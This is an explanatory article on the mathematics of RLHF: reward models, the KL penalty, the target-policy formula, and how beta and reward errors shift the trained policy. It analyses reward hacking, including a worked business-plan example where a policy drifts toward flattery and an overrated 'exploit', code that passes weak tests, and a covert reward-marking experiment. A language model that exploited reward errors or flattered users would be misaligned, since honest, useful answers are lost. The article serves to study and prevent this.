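# How the reference policy and the reward function shape RLHF, and why the result can be undesirable

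## How RLHF uses a reward function and a reference policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their responses. A language model acquires its general abilities in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. A model that predicts text well may still ignore an instruction or invent facts. RLHF corrects this using a reward function and a reference policy. The reward function scores each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reference policy is usually a frozen copy of the model that training started from, and the trained model incurs a larger penalty the further it moves from this policy.

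The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning. For a language model, it means the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Here, π is the policy being trained and π_ref is the reference policy.

Researchers first used human comparisons in this way to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to pretrained language models, training a version of GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction in a given style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. It took the penalty from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues on music and dialogue. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) concentrated on Reddit summaries. People preferred the output of its 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written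 summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned from written examples alone. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to general instructions, producing InstructGPT. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, credit this line of work with setting the standard template for training assistants.

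### From demonstrations to a reward model

RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good responses to a set of prompts, and the pretrained model learns to reproduce them. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage.

The next step is to collect comparisons. The model generates several responses to the same prompt, and a labeller ranks them. Ziegler and colleagues first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but two good labellers would often use the scale differently, and scores drifted during training as labellers got used to the changing output. Comparisons avoid both problems. A single ranking also provides many comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues showed each labeller between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

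A reward model then turns these choices into scores. It is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, which ties the probability of a preference to the difference between two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

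Suppose the reward model gives one response 2.0 and another 1.0. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeller will choose the first response about 73% of the time. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller picks the first response and 1.31 if they pick the second, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more.

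The comparisons determine only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as scores of 2 and 1, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. therefore shifted the scores after training so that the human-written responses averaged zero.

Reward models of this kind are useful but far from exact. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, they predicted the choices of labellers outside their training data 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so part of the error comes from disagreement about what a good response is.

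### Reward minus a penalty

In the last stage the policy generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores each complete response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy. The early work used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update. Training aims to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the first term is the average reward over prompts and over the policy's own responses. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, here likewise averaged over prompts. The KL coefficient β is the price, in units of reward, of one unit of that movement. For a given reward function, reference policy and positive β, exactly one distribution maximises the expression, and that distribution is the target policy.

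For a single prompt, the divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the trained policy, of the log ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], summed over all responses y.

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. If training moves the policy to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37 nats. A policy that always answered A would have a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The divergence depends heavily on the probabilities the reference policy assigns. If the reference policy gave A a 1% chance, the divergence of a policy that always answered A would be about 4.6 nats, and if it gave A no chance, the divergence would be infinite.

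If A earns a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, raising the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.9. With β at 0.1, the penalty is less than 0.04, so the change is clearly worthwhile. With β at 2, the penalty is 0.74, which leaves a net value of 0.16, compared with 0.5 if the policy had not changed. Whether a large change is worthwhile therefore depends on β as well as the reward function.

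Some authors report the total KL for a whole response and others report the average per token, so published figures can't always be compared directly. The total is the sum, over the response's tokens, of the differences in log probability between the trained policy and the reference policy. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for totals of 6 nats (for vividly descriptive text) and 10 nats (for cheerful text) over continuations of 24 tokens, or 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. In a response of 500 tokens, a total of 10 nats would average only 0.02 nats per token, a very slight change. Ouyang and colleagues apply the penalty at each token, but the per-token log ratios still add up to the log ratio for the full response.

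Summing over all possible responses is impossible in practice. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, part of a course on post-training, describes the usual estimate, which samples responses from the current policy, scores their tokens under both the current policy and the reference policy, and subtracts one score from the other. The reference policy therefore has to stay in memory throughout training. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count four models in a PPO run: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a value model, which predicts how much reward to expect.

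The coefficient β alone does not determine how far the policy moves from the reference policy in a finite run. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For some experiments, they therefore set a target divergence and used a controller that adjusted β by up to 2% per step to keep the run near it. In others, they fixed β at 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit summaries.

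Stiennon and colleagues include the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues had a further reason in their style tasks, where they asked labellers to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. In that design, part of the standard for a good response came from the reference policy, so the reward model did not have to learn it.

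### One starting model, three jobs

The standard recipe uses a single SFT model for several purposes, and an explanation of why a training run went wrong has to distinguish between them.

Training starts from the reference policy. Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the policy produces, so the starting model determines which behaviours get any feedback in the early steps. The penalty is also measured against the reference policy, which therefore affects how much each response is penalised, as in the two-response example above. Finally, the reference policy generated most of the responses that labellers compared, so it determines where the reward model's scores are supported by evidence. Stiennon and colleagues used their supervised model in all three ways, and also initialised the reward model from its weights.

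A policy that stays close to the reference policy also stays close to the comparison data, because both come from the same model. As the policy moves away, the reward model becomes less reliable, and fresh comparisons can restore some of that reliability. Ziegler and colleagues tested a version in which labellers kept judging samples from the current policy while the reward model was retrained 19 times. This made little difference in the style tasks but mattered for summarisation, where policies trained only on the original model's samples often produced inaccurate summaries. Ouyang and colleagues collected most of their comparisons from the supervised models and some from policies already trained with reinforcement learning.

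Developers can also start training from one model and penalise distance from another, or reuse comparisons that came from a third. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the reference model as the strong, general model from the previous training stage. This arrangement is common, but the objective doesn't require it.

### Proxy reward and true reward

Training maximises a score called the proxy reward. The true reward is the quality that the designers want, and no program computes it. Researchers estimate it by asking people to judge the trained policy's output afresh, or they build an artificial setting in which they know it. Ziegler and colleagues built such a setting for one experiment by replacing the human judge with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. They measured how well a reward model could learn the classifier's judgments from a limited number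 of questions. With 20,000 to 60,000 questions, training on the learned reward did nearly as well as training on the classifier directly.

One reason proxy and true reward can differ with human judges is that the reward model mispredicts what labellers prefer. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to make small improvements to summaries, then checked whether others preferred the edited versions. When the edit made the summary shorter, human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The reward model was more biased towards length than the evaluators were.

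The other reason is that labellers may reward something the designers never wanted. The summarisation policies of Ziegler and colleagues learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Labellers still preferred the results to human-written summaries in 96% and 84% of comparisons, respectively. Their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and copied text is quick to check. Copying did make the summaries accurate, since by the researchers' own count 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries contained only supported statements. But it was a poor match for what the researchers had set out to train. A more accurate reward model would not have helped, because it would have more faithfully learned the labellers' preference for copying.

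Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the response and returns a score, for example by comparing a final answer with an answer key or by running unit tests on code. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes this as replacing pairwise preferences with deterministic checks. The rest of the loop is the same, and the objective may keep the KL penalty, although Lambert notes that many recent recipes for reasoning models leave it out. RLVR is not strictly RLHF, because no human judgement enters the reward.

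*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the main advantage of RLVR is that it has no reward-model error, and lists only one remaining failure: solutions that pass the check without being correct, such as code that exploits weak tests. But if the true reward includes anything beyond the checked task, a model can also fail by getting worse at the rest. In *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of a family of open models, some runs of the 8-billion-parameter model reached 89.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 87.6% for the version the developers chose. Those runs answered more of the mathematics problems correctly but tended to do worse on other tests, and the developers wanted the model to be good at other tasks too.

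### What counts as an undesirable policy

The result of RLHF can be undesirable in several ways, with different causes. In the simplest case, the trained policy's true quality is lower than that of the model it started from, at least on some tasks. Ouyang and colleagues found that their models did worse than GPT-3 on public tests of reading comprehension and translation, and they largely fixed this by mixing pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning. A policy may also exploit scoring errors, for instance by writing longer answers because the reward model overvalues length. It may also become harmful or misleading. Manning's outline of a textbook chapter on the subject mentions mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow but that leads to an extremely wrong answer.

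Loss of diversity is a separate fault. A policy that always gives the same good answer can be less useful than its predecessor for tasks such as fiction or brainstorming. The last outcome is failure to improve, where training leaves the policy roughly unchanged even though better responses exist and the reward function would have scored them higher. Such a run does no damage, so it is easy to overlook.

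Two runs by Ziegler and colleagues show different ways the reward function and the reference policy can fail. In one, they rewarded positive sentiment and removed the penalty for departing from the reference policy. The policy produced ungrammatical strings of repeated words and continued very different passages in almost the same way. In the other, a coding error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Together, the reversals trained the policy towards the lowest-rated content while still keeping it close to natural language. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the policy soon wrote only that, in fluent prose, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

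## The policy that the objective asks for, and how it shifts with each input

For a single prompt, the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty has an exact formula:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The target policy π* multiplies the reference probability of each response y by exp(r(y)/β), which grows exponentially with the response's reward, and then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. A real model has too many possible responses to compute Z, but we can derive most of the useful consequences without it.

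### Deriving the formula

For one prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

The problem is to choose the probabilities π(y) that make J as large as possible while still adding up to 1. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, solves it with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which measures how much J would gain from a little extra probability to hand out. At the maximum, that gain must be the same for every response. If it were larger for one response than for another, moving some probability from the second to the first would raise J. Differentiating J with respect to π(y) turns this condition into an equation:

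r(y) − β · ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − β = λ.

Rearranging gives

ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] = r(y)/β − (λ + β)/β.

The last term is the same for every response, so taking exponentials of both sides gives π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) times a constant. The constant must be 1/Z for the probabilities to add up to 1. J is strictly concave, meaning that a blend of two different policies always scores higher than the average of their scores weighted in the same proportions, so this maximum is the only one. Fan's proof assumes that β is positive, that rewards have an upper limit, and that the reference policy gives some probability to every response the trained policy can produce.

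The formula also shows how much a policy loses by differing from the target. Solving it for the reward gives r(y) = β · ln[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β · ln Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, so maximising reward minus the penalty is the same as minimising the divergence from the target policy. Every policy falls short of the maximum by exactly β times that divergence.

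### Three responses to one prompt

Suppose a user asks a model to assess a weak business plan, and the designers want an honest answer. The model has three possible responses. The reference policy gives an honest assessment with probability 0.70, a flattering one with probability 0.299, and an exploit with probability 0.001. The exploit is a useless text that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. The proxy rewards are 1 for honesty, 1.5 for flattery and 4 for the exploit. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these rewards imply that labellers would choose flattery over honesty 62% of the time and the exploit over honesty 95% of the time.

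At β = 1, the exponential factors are 2.72, 4.48 and 54.6. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 1.903, 1.340 and 0.055, which add up to a Z of 3.297. Dividing by Z gives probabilities of 57.7%, 40.6% and 1.7%. As a check, the derivation implies that reward minus β times the log ratio should be the same for all three responses, and it is 1.19 for each. The exploit's extra reward is exactly offset by the penalty for its increase in probability.

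The table repeats the calculation for smaller values of β and for two attempted repairs.

| Setting | Honest | Flattering | Exploit | Average proxy reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 70.0% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 1.15 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 57.7% | 40.6% | 1.7% | 1.25 | 0.06 |
| β = 0.5 | 36.5% | 42.4% | 21.1% | 1.84 | 1.04 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.4% | 1.3% | 98.2% | 3.95 | 6.71 |
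| β = 0.25, exploit's reward cut to 3 | 11.9% | 37.5% | 50.6% | 2.20 | 3.03 |
| β = 0.25, exploit's reference probability cut to 0.00001 | 15.4% | 48.8% | 35.8% | 2.32 | 3.76 |

(In the last row, the flattering response's reference probability rises to 0.29999 so that the total stays at 1.)

The first three settings listed below the reference policy differ only in β. Halving β from 1 to 0.5 makes the exploit nearly 13 times more likely, and halving it again makes the exploit almost certain. The average proxy reward rises each time, so a developer who watched only that number would think the policy was steadily improving.

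The result at β = 0.25 is the correct solution to the stated problem, so a better optimiser would only bring the policy closer to the exploit. A policy that always gave the exploit would have a divergence of ln 1000, or 6.9 nats. The penalty would be about 1.73, leaving a net value of 2.27, compared with 1.15 for the unchanged reference policy and 0.91 for a policy that always answered honestly.

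### Why β amplifies rewards but leaves the reference alone

Dividing the formula for one response y by the formula for another, y′, removes Z. Taking logarithms then gives the log-odds identity:

ln[π*(y)/π*(y′)] = ln[π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] + [r(y) − r(y′)]/β.

The log-odds of two responses (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) under the target policy equal their log-odds under the reference policy plus the reward difference divided by β. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) use this relation to show that the probability ratio changes exponentially with the difference in reward. Two responses with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under the reference policy, whatever the value of β, which matters for diversity.

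The reference log-odds of the exploit against the honest answer are ln(0.001/0.70), or −6.55. The exploit's reward is 3 higher, so the target log-odds are −6.55 + 3/β. They are −3.55 at β = 1, −0.55 at β = 0.5 and 5.45 at β = 0.25. At β = 0.25, the exploit is about 233 times as likely as the honest answer. The two are equally likely when β is about 0.46.

Under the identity, a change in the reference log-odds changes the target log-odds by the same amount at any β, whereas a change in the reward difference is multiplied by 1/β. Which repair works better therefore depends on β.

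At β = 0.25, cutting the exploit's reward by 1 lowers its log-odds against either alternative by 4 and leaves its probability at 51%. Cutting its reference probability by a factor of 100 lowers the log-odds by about 4.6 and leaves its probability at 36%. At β = 1, the reference cut still lowers the log-odds by about 4.6, but the reward cut lowers them by only 1. The exploit's probability falls from 1.7% to 0.6% with the reward cut and to 0.02% with the reference cut.

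At β = 0.05 both repairs fail, and the exploit keeps more than 99.9% of the probability. To push it below 1% by changing only one input, developers would have to cut either its reference probability to about 6 × 10⁻²⁵ or its reward score to about 1.56, barely above the score for flattery. When the penalty is weak, a low reference probability does much less to suppress a bad response, and small errors in the reward can change the policy a lot.

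Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that a labeller prefers one response to another are the exponential of the difference in their rewards. The identity therefore implies that the target multiplies the reference odds by the preference odds raised to the power 1/β. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and labellers prefer one of them 55% of the time, which is odds of 1.22 to 1. The target then favours that response by 1.22 to 1 at β = 1 and by 7.4 to 1 at β = 0.1. If labellers prefer it 73% of the time, the ratio at β = 0.1 is more than 20,000 to 1, even though labellers chose the other response 27% of the time.

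### How far a small reward error can move the target

Suppose two reward functions, r₁ and r₂, differ by at most ε on every response to a prompt. They could be the same reward model before and after a small correction. With the same reference policy and the same β, the ratio of the two target probabilities for a response y is

π₂*(y)/π₁*(y) = exp([r₂(y) − r₁(y)]/β) · Z₁/Z₂.

The first factor is at most exp(ε/β). Each term in the sum Z₁ is at most exp(ε/β) times the matching term in Z₂, so Z₁/Z₂ is at most exp(ε/β) too. The product is therefore at most exp(2ε/β). Swapping the two reward functions gives the same limit for a decrease, so no response's probability can rise or fall by more than this factor.

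With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the limit is exp(4), or about 55. An error of 0.1 in each score can change the gap between two scores by 0.2, enough to turn an even preference into a 55% to 45% split. Developers would need hundreds of comparisons to detect such a difference reliably.

Rare responses can come close to the limit. If a response has a target probability of 0.01%, and the error raises its score by 0.1 while lowering every other score by 0.1, its probability rises to 0.54%, a factor of 54. A response that starts at 1% rises to 36%. These are worst cases, in which all the errors favor the same response. An error that raises every score equally has no effect.

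*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (Aminian, Asadi et al., 2025) calculates how a response's probability, π*(y), changes when only that response's reward changes very slightly. The rate of change is π*(y) · [1 − π*(y)]/β per unit of reward, which is highest when the probability is one half. At β = 0.05, the highest rate is 5, so a reward change of 0.01 moves the probability by about five percentage points.

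In the three-response example, the rate for the exploit is 0.02 at β = 1, 0.33 at β = 0.5 and 0.07 at β = 0.25. It falls at β = 0.25 because the exploit already has nearly all the probability. A small correction to the reward is therefore most useful before the exploit has most of the probability. Cutting the exploit's reward by 0.1 lowers its probability from 21% to 18% at β = 0.5, but only from 98% to 97% at β = 0.25.

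*Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that added small changes to the reward to leave a detectable mark on models trained with a company's scoring service. One language model scored another's answers to coding and mathematics problems from 0 to 100. The researchers instructed the scoring model to add five points when a sufficiently good answer followed a chosen convention, such as a style of quotation mark or a closing "So", and to subtract five when it followed the alternative. This could change the gap between two answers' scores by at most ten points, so answers more than ten points apart kept their order.

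In all eight tests, the marked models followed the chosen convention more often than models trained on unaltered scores. Among correct answers that used either convention, the increase was 18 to 65 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 6 to 12 for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy on the problems changed by between −0.3 and +2.1 points. Good answers can use either convention, so the ordinary score did little to counteract the nudge.

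The experiment supports the direction of the formula's predictions more than their exact values. The scores came from a language model instead of people. The training algorithm, GRPO, also rescales the rewards within each group of answers to the same problem, so a five-point change doesn't have a fixed size relative to β. Li and colleagues also treat the formula as a qualitative guide.

Without the penalty, the bound disappears. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that when several choices tie for the highest value, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make the optimal policy jump from one to another. The policy does not jump if the best choice stays unique under small changes. The paper also proves that an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability, removes the jumps but makes the policy's behaviour more random. When the number of responses is finite, an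 entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference policy gives every response the same probability, so the target formula also covers this case.

If two responses have equal rewards and equal reference probabilities, and one reward then rises by 0.001, the size of the effect depends on β. Without a penalty, the probability of the favoured response goes to 100%. With a penalty, it goes to 50.5% at β = 0.05 and to 99.995% at β = 0.0001. The probability is a continuous function of the reward for any positive β, but when β is very small, the change is in practice almost the same as a jump.

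### Changes that have no effect, and changes that do

Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the target unchanged, because it multiplies every numerator and every term in Z by the same factor. The constant can differ between prompts, so a reward model that lowers the scores of all answers to a hard question by the same amount does not change the target. The zero point that developers choose for the scores does not affect it either.

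Multiplying all the rewards by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Rewards of 1, 1.5 and 4 at β = 0.25 give the same target as rewards of 4, 6 and 16 at β = 1. Readers can therefore tell little about the strength of the penalty from a published β unless they also know the scale of the rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this scale depends on how consistently labellers choose. A 73% preference corresponds to a score gap of 1, and a 90% preference to a gap of 2.2. Retraining the reward model on more consistent comparisons may widen the gaps, which weakens the penalty even if β stays the same. The strength of the penalty can also vary between prompts. If a reward model spreads its scores more widely on coding questions than on poetry, the same β holds the policy less closely to the reference policy on coding.

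Other changes that preserve the order of the responses can still alter the target considerably. Suppose the exploit's reward falls from 4 to 1.6, which is still the highest of the three, followed by flattery's and then honesty's. At β = 0.25, the exploit's probability falls from 98% to 0.4%, while flattery rises to 76% and honesty to 24%. A test that counts only how often a reward model ranks pairs correctly would score both versions the same, because it ignores the size of the gaps between rewards.

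If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, the target policy does too, however high the reward, because the formula multiplies the reward factor by the reference probability. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore considers only policies whose possible responses are also possible under the reference policy. Aminian and colleagues analyse the case where developers penalise distance from several reference models at once. The target then uses a weighted geometric mean of the models' probabilities, so a response has zero probability if any one of the models gives it zero.

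Language models normally give every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, so exact zeros are uncommon. Very small probabilities are a more practical obstacle. For a response to become as likely as an alternative with a much higher reference probability, its reward must be higher by β times the difference in their reference log probabilities. If that difference is 100 nats, the reward must be 10 higher at β = 0.1 and 100 higher at β = 1. This requirement protects the policy against nonsense that the reward model overrates, but it also holds back good responses that the reference policy almost never produces.

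### The target as a Bayesian update

Bayes' rule updates prior probabilities by multiplying each by the likelihood of new evidence and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The formula for the target policy has the same form. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the target policy as the posterior, the updated distribution. In this view, the target policy gives the responses that the original model would give if they also had to satisfy the reward function.

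Their derivation treats exp(r) as the probability that a response is acceptable. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so rewards can't exceed 0. Subtracting the highest reward from every score meets this limit and leaves the target unchanged. In the three-response example, the scores become −3, −2.5 and 0. If we draw responses from the reference policy and keep each one with probability exp(r/β), the ones we keep follow the target distribution exactly. At β = 1, this filter keeps 5% of the honest responses, 8% of the flattering ones and every exploit. At β = 0.25, it keeps about 6 in a million honest responses, 45 in a million flattering ones and every exploit, and only about one draw in 980 passes overall.

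Korbak and colleagues discuss a simpler filter that discards every response containing a curse word. The remaining responses keep their relative probabilities, so the model stops cursing and otherwise writes as before. They use this comparison to connect RLHF with methods that select among a model's outputs without changing its weights. Fan describes a supervised method that draws responses from the reference policy, weights each by exp(r/β), and trains the model to imitate them. With enough samples and a sufficiently flexible model, this approaches the same target.

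The Bayesian reading clarifies the purpose of the KL penalty, which is to make the original model a prior so that the target can keep its fluency and range. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, or spreads it among those that tie. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even with perfect exploration and a reward function that captured human preferences exactly. A model that gives only its single best text loses the original's variety and no longer expresses any uncertainty. Even with the penalty, the evidence can overwhelm the prior at a low β, as the exploit does in the example.

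The reading also separates two kinds of failure. Developers may specify the wrong target, or training may fail to approximate the target they specified. The 98% exploit policy is a wrong target, so better optimisation makes the outcome worse. If training never discovers the exploit, it has failed to approximate the target, but users are better off.

The analogy has limits. In ordinary Bayesian inference, a model of how the data arose determines how strongly the evidence counts, whereas in RLHF developers set that strength by choosing β. Fan therefore calls the target a generalised Bayes posterior, or Gibbs posterior. The analogy also doesn't establish that the reward is good evidence. Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given and acknowledge that a policy can exploit its errors. They also say that their account offers little help with choosing β and doesn't yet explain why average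 reward during training rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, as Bai and colleagues found in 2022.

The formula gives the best of all possible distributions, but a training run may not reach it. A network with a fixed number of weights may be unable to represent that distribution, and *From Approximation to Emergence* describes PPO as optimising the objective only approximately. Training may also miss rare responses. In the example, 100 responses sampled from the reference policy have about a 90% chance of containing no exploit. If the exploit never appeared during a run at β = 0.25, the rewards would push the policy towards 76% flattery and 24% honesty.

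Two training procedures with the same target policy can still produce different results. Some developers periodically replace the reference policy with the current trained policy. If each round reached its target, k rounds at a given β would lead to the same policy as one round at β/k. In the example, two rounds at β = 0.5 would raise the exploit's probability from 0.1% to 21% and then to 98%, the same as a single round at β = 0.25. In Bayesian terms, this is updating on the same evidence more than once. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resetting the reference policy with lowering β in real training runs. The two procedures matched on proxy reward, as expected, but resetting produced a significantly higher true reward, which the paper attributes to how the optimisation proceeds.

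## How changes in the reward function change the trained policy

Two reward functions meant for the same goal can train noticeably different policies. Ziegler and colleagues trained two GPT-2 policies to write cheerful fiction, one using a reward model fitted to 5,000 human comparisons and the other using their classifier of Amazon reviews directly. When labellers compared continuations of the same passages, they preferred the first policy's 77% of the time. The first policy had an advantage because these labellers came from the same workforce that had supplied the comparisons, but cheerful reviews are also a poor guide to cheerful fiction.

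Those two rewards obviously differ, but other differences are harder to spot, because reward models that do equally well on the usual test can still give different scores to the responses the trained policy produces.

### What test accuracy leaves open

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out from its training data. Its accuracy is the share of pairs where it scores the labeller's chosen response higher. Most of these pairs come from the reference policy or similar models, so the scores it gives to responses those models rarely produce hardly affect its accuracy.

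In the business-plan example, the reference policy gives the useless but overrated exploit 0.1% of the time. If the test pairs come from this policy, about 0.2% of them contain the exploit. Suppose one reward model scores the exploit at 4, another scores it at 0, and their scores match on honest and flattering responses. Their accuracies can differ by at most 0.2 percentage points. On a test of 10,000 pairs, chance alone typically shifts the measured accuracy by about half a percentage point. Yet at β = 0.25, the first model's target policy gives the exploit 98% of the time. The second model's target policy gives a flattering response 76% of the time, an honest one 24% of the time, and the exploit almost never.

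Training also selects for such errors because it raises the probability of high-scoring responses, including those that score highly because the reward model overrates them. Testing can miss the largest overestimates when they occur on responses that the comparisons barely covered.

### Reward models that differ only in their random seeds

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with reward models that differed only in their random seeds, which set the chance elements of training, such as a network's initial weights. They pretrained five copies of Google's language model T5 and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human comparisons. This gave 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes. The tasks included summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant.

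The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, accuracy averaged 71.4% for summaries and 69.2% for the assistant task, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 percentage points.

The researchers then sampled 16 summaries of each post from one policy and recorded which one each reward model scored highest. Two of the largest reward models chose the same summary 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% of the time if they did not, compared with 6% by chance. Choosing the best of n samples is a mild form of optimisation. It changes no weights, and the resulting policy diverges from the original by at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 nats for 16 samples. The reward models therefore disagreed about the best response even at a small distance from the original policy.

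When a reward model was used to select the best of 64 samples per post, the selected samples scored 2.21 points above an average sample on that model. The gain was 1.96 points when measured with reward models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 points with models from other runs. By the last measure, about a quarter of the apparent improvement was specific to the model used for selection. Bai and colleagues had used one reward model to train a policy and a second, fitted to separate comparisons, to evaluate it. Both reward models started from models pretrained on the same data, so Eisenstein and colleagues argue that the gap between the two scores may understate how far the policy exploited the first reward model.

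Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement between reward models. Every 2,000 steps, the researchers took five summaries of each post from the current policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell most at low values of β and was lowest between reward models from different pretraining runs.

The table gives results for summarisation policies trained with β = 0.01. The scores come from a larger reward model, which has an accuracy of 79.5% and stands in for the true reward.

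| Size of each reward model | Accuracy of one model | Policy's score, one reward model | Policy's score, average of five with shared pretraining | Policy's score, average of five with separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8% | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 69.3% | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 71.4% | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

More accurate reward models trained better policies, but the size of the benefit varied. With single reward models, the first step up in size raised accuracy by 3.5 points and the policy's score by 3.2. The next step raised accuracy by 2.1 points but the score by only 0.3. Under a stronger penalty (β = 0.3), the three policies scored −0.78, −0.39 and −0.30, so the first step raised the score by only 0.4. A strong penalty can therefore hide differences between reward models that become large under a weak one.

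### What averaging several reward models repairs

If separately trained reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores in an ensemble should cancel some of those mistakes, because a response that one model badly overrates will usually get ordinary scores from the others. The last two columns of the table confirm this, since all six ensembles trained better policies than the single models of the same size. Pretraining the reward models separately helped further at the two smaller sizes but made almost no difference at the largest.

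The reward models in an ensemble need a common zero point. Suppose one model scores two responses at 102 and 101, and another scores them at 1 and 3. An ensemble that takes the minimum would always use the second model's scores. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. They tried combining the scores using the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation, and found only small differences between these methods.

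They also had PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen the comparison data, judge the policies' responses. Ensembles still did better than single models, but PaLM 2's ratings showed more cases where quality fell as the policy moved further from the reference policy. A judge trained on the same comparisons as the reward models is likely to share some of their errors, so it can overrate the policy.

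Pretraining five models from scratch takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes its own reward model, lists several designs that need less. Developers can put several output layers on one shared network, train several small sets of add-on weights, or average the parameters of several models into one. The paper cites a comparison in which add-on weights protected better against reward hacking (exploiting errors in the reward) than separate output layers did. But in the work on add-on weights and parameter averaging that Eisenstein and colleagues discuss, the models share their pretraining, so they lack the diversity from separate pretraining that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' own experiments.

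### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Averaging reward models does not correct an error that they all share. In the comparison data for the assistant task, about 8% of responses contained a list, and the rate was similar for preferred and rejected responses. After training with the ensemble, or with any of three of the five individual reward models, about half of the policy's answers contained lists. This change could not be predicted from the reward models' accuracy, which was nearly the same for all of them.

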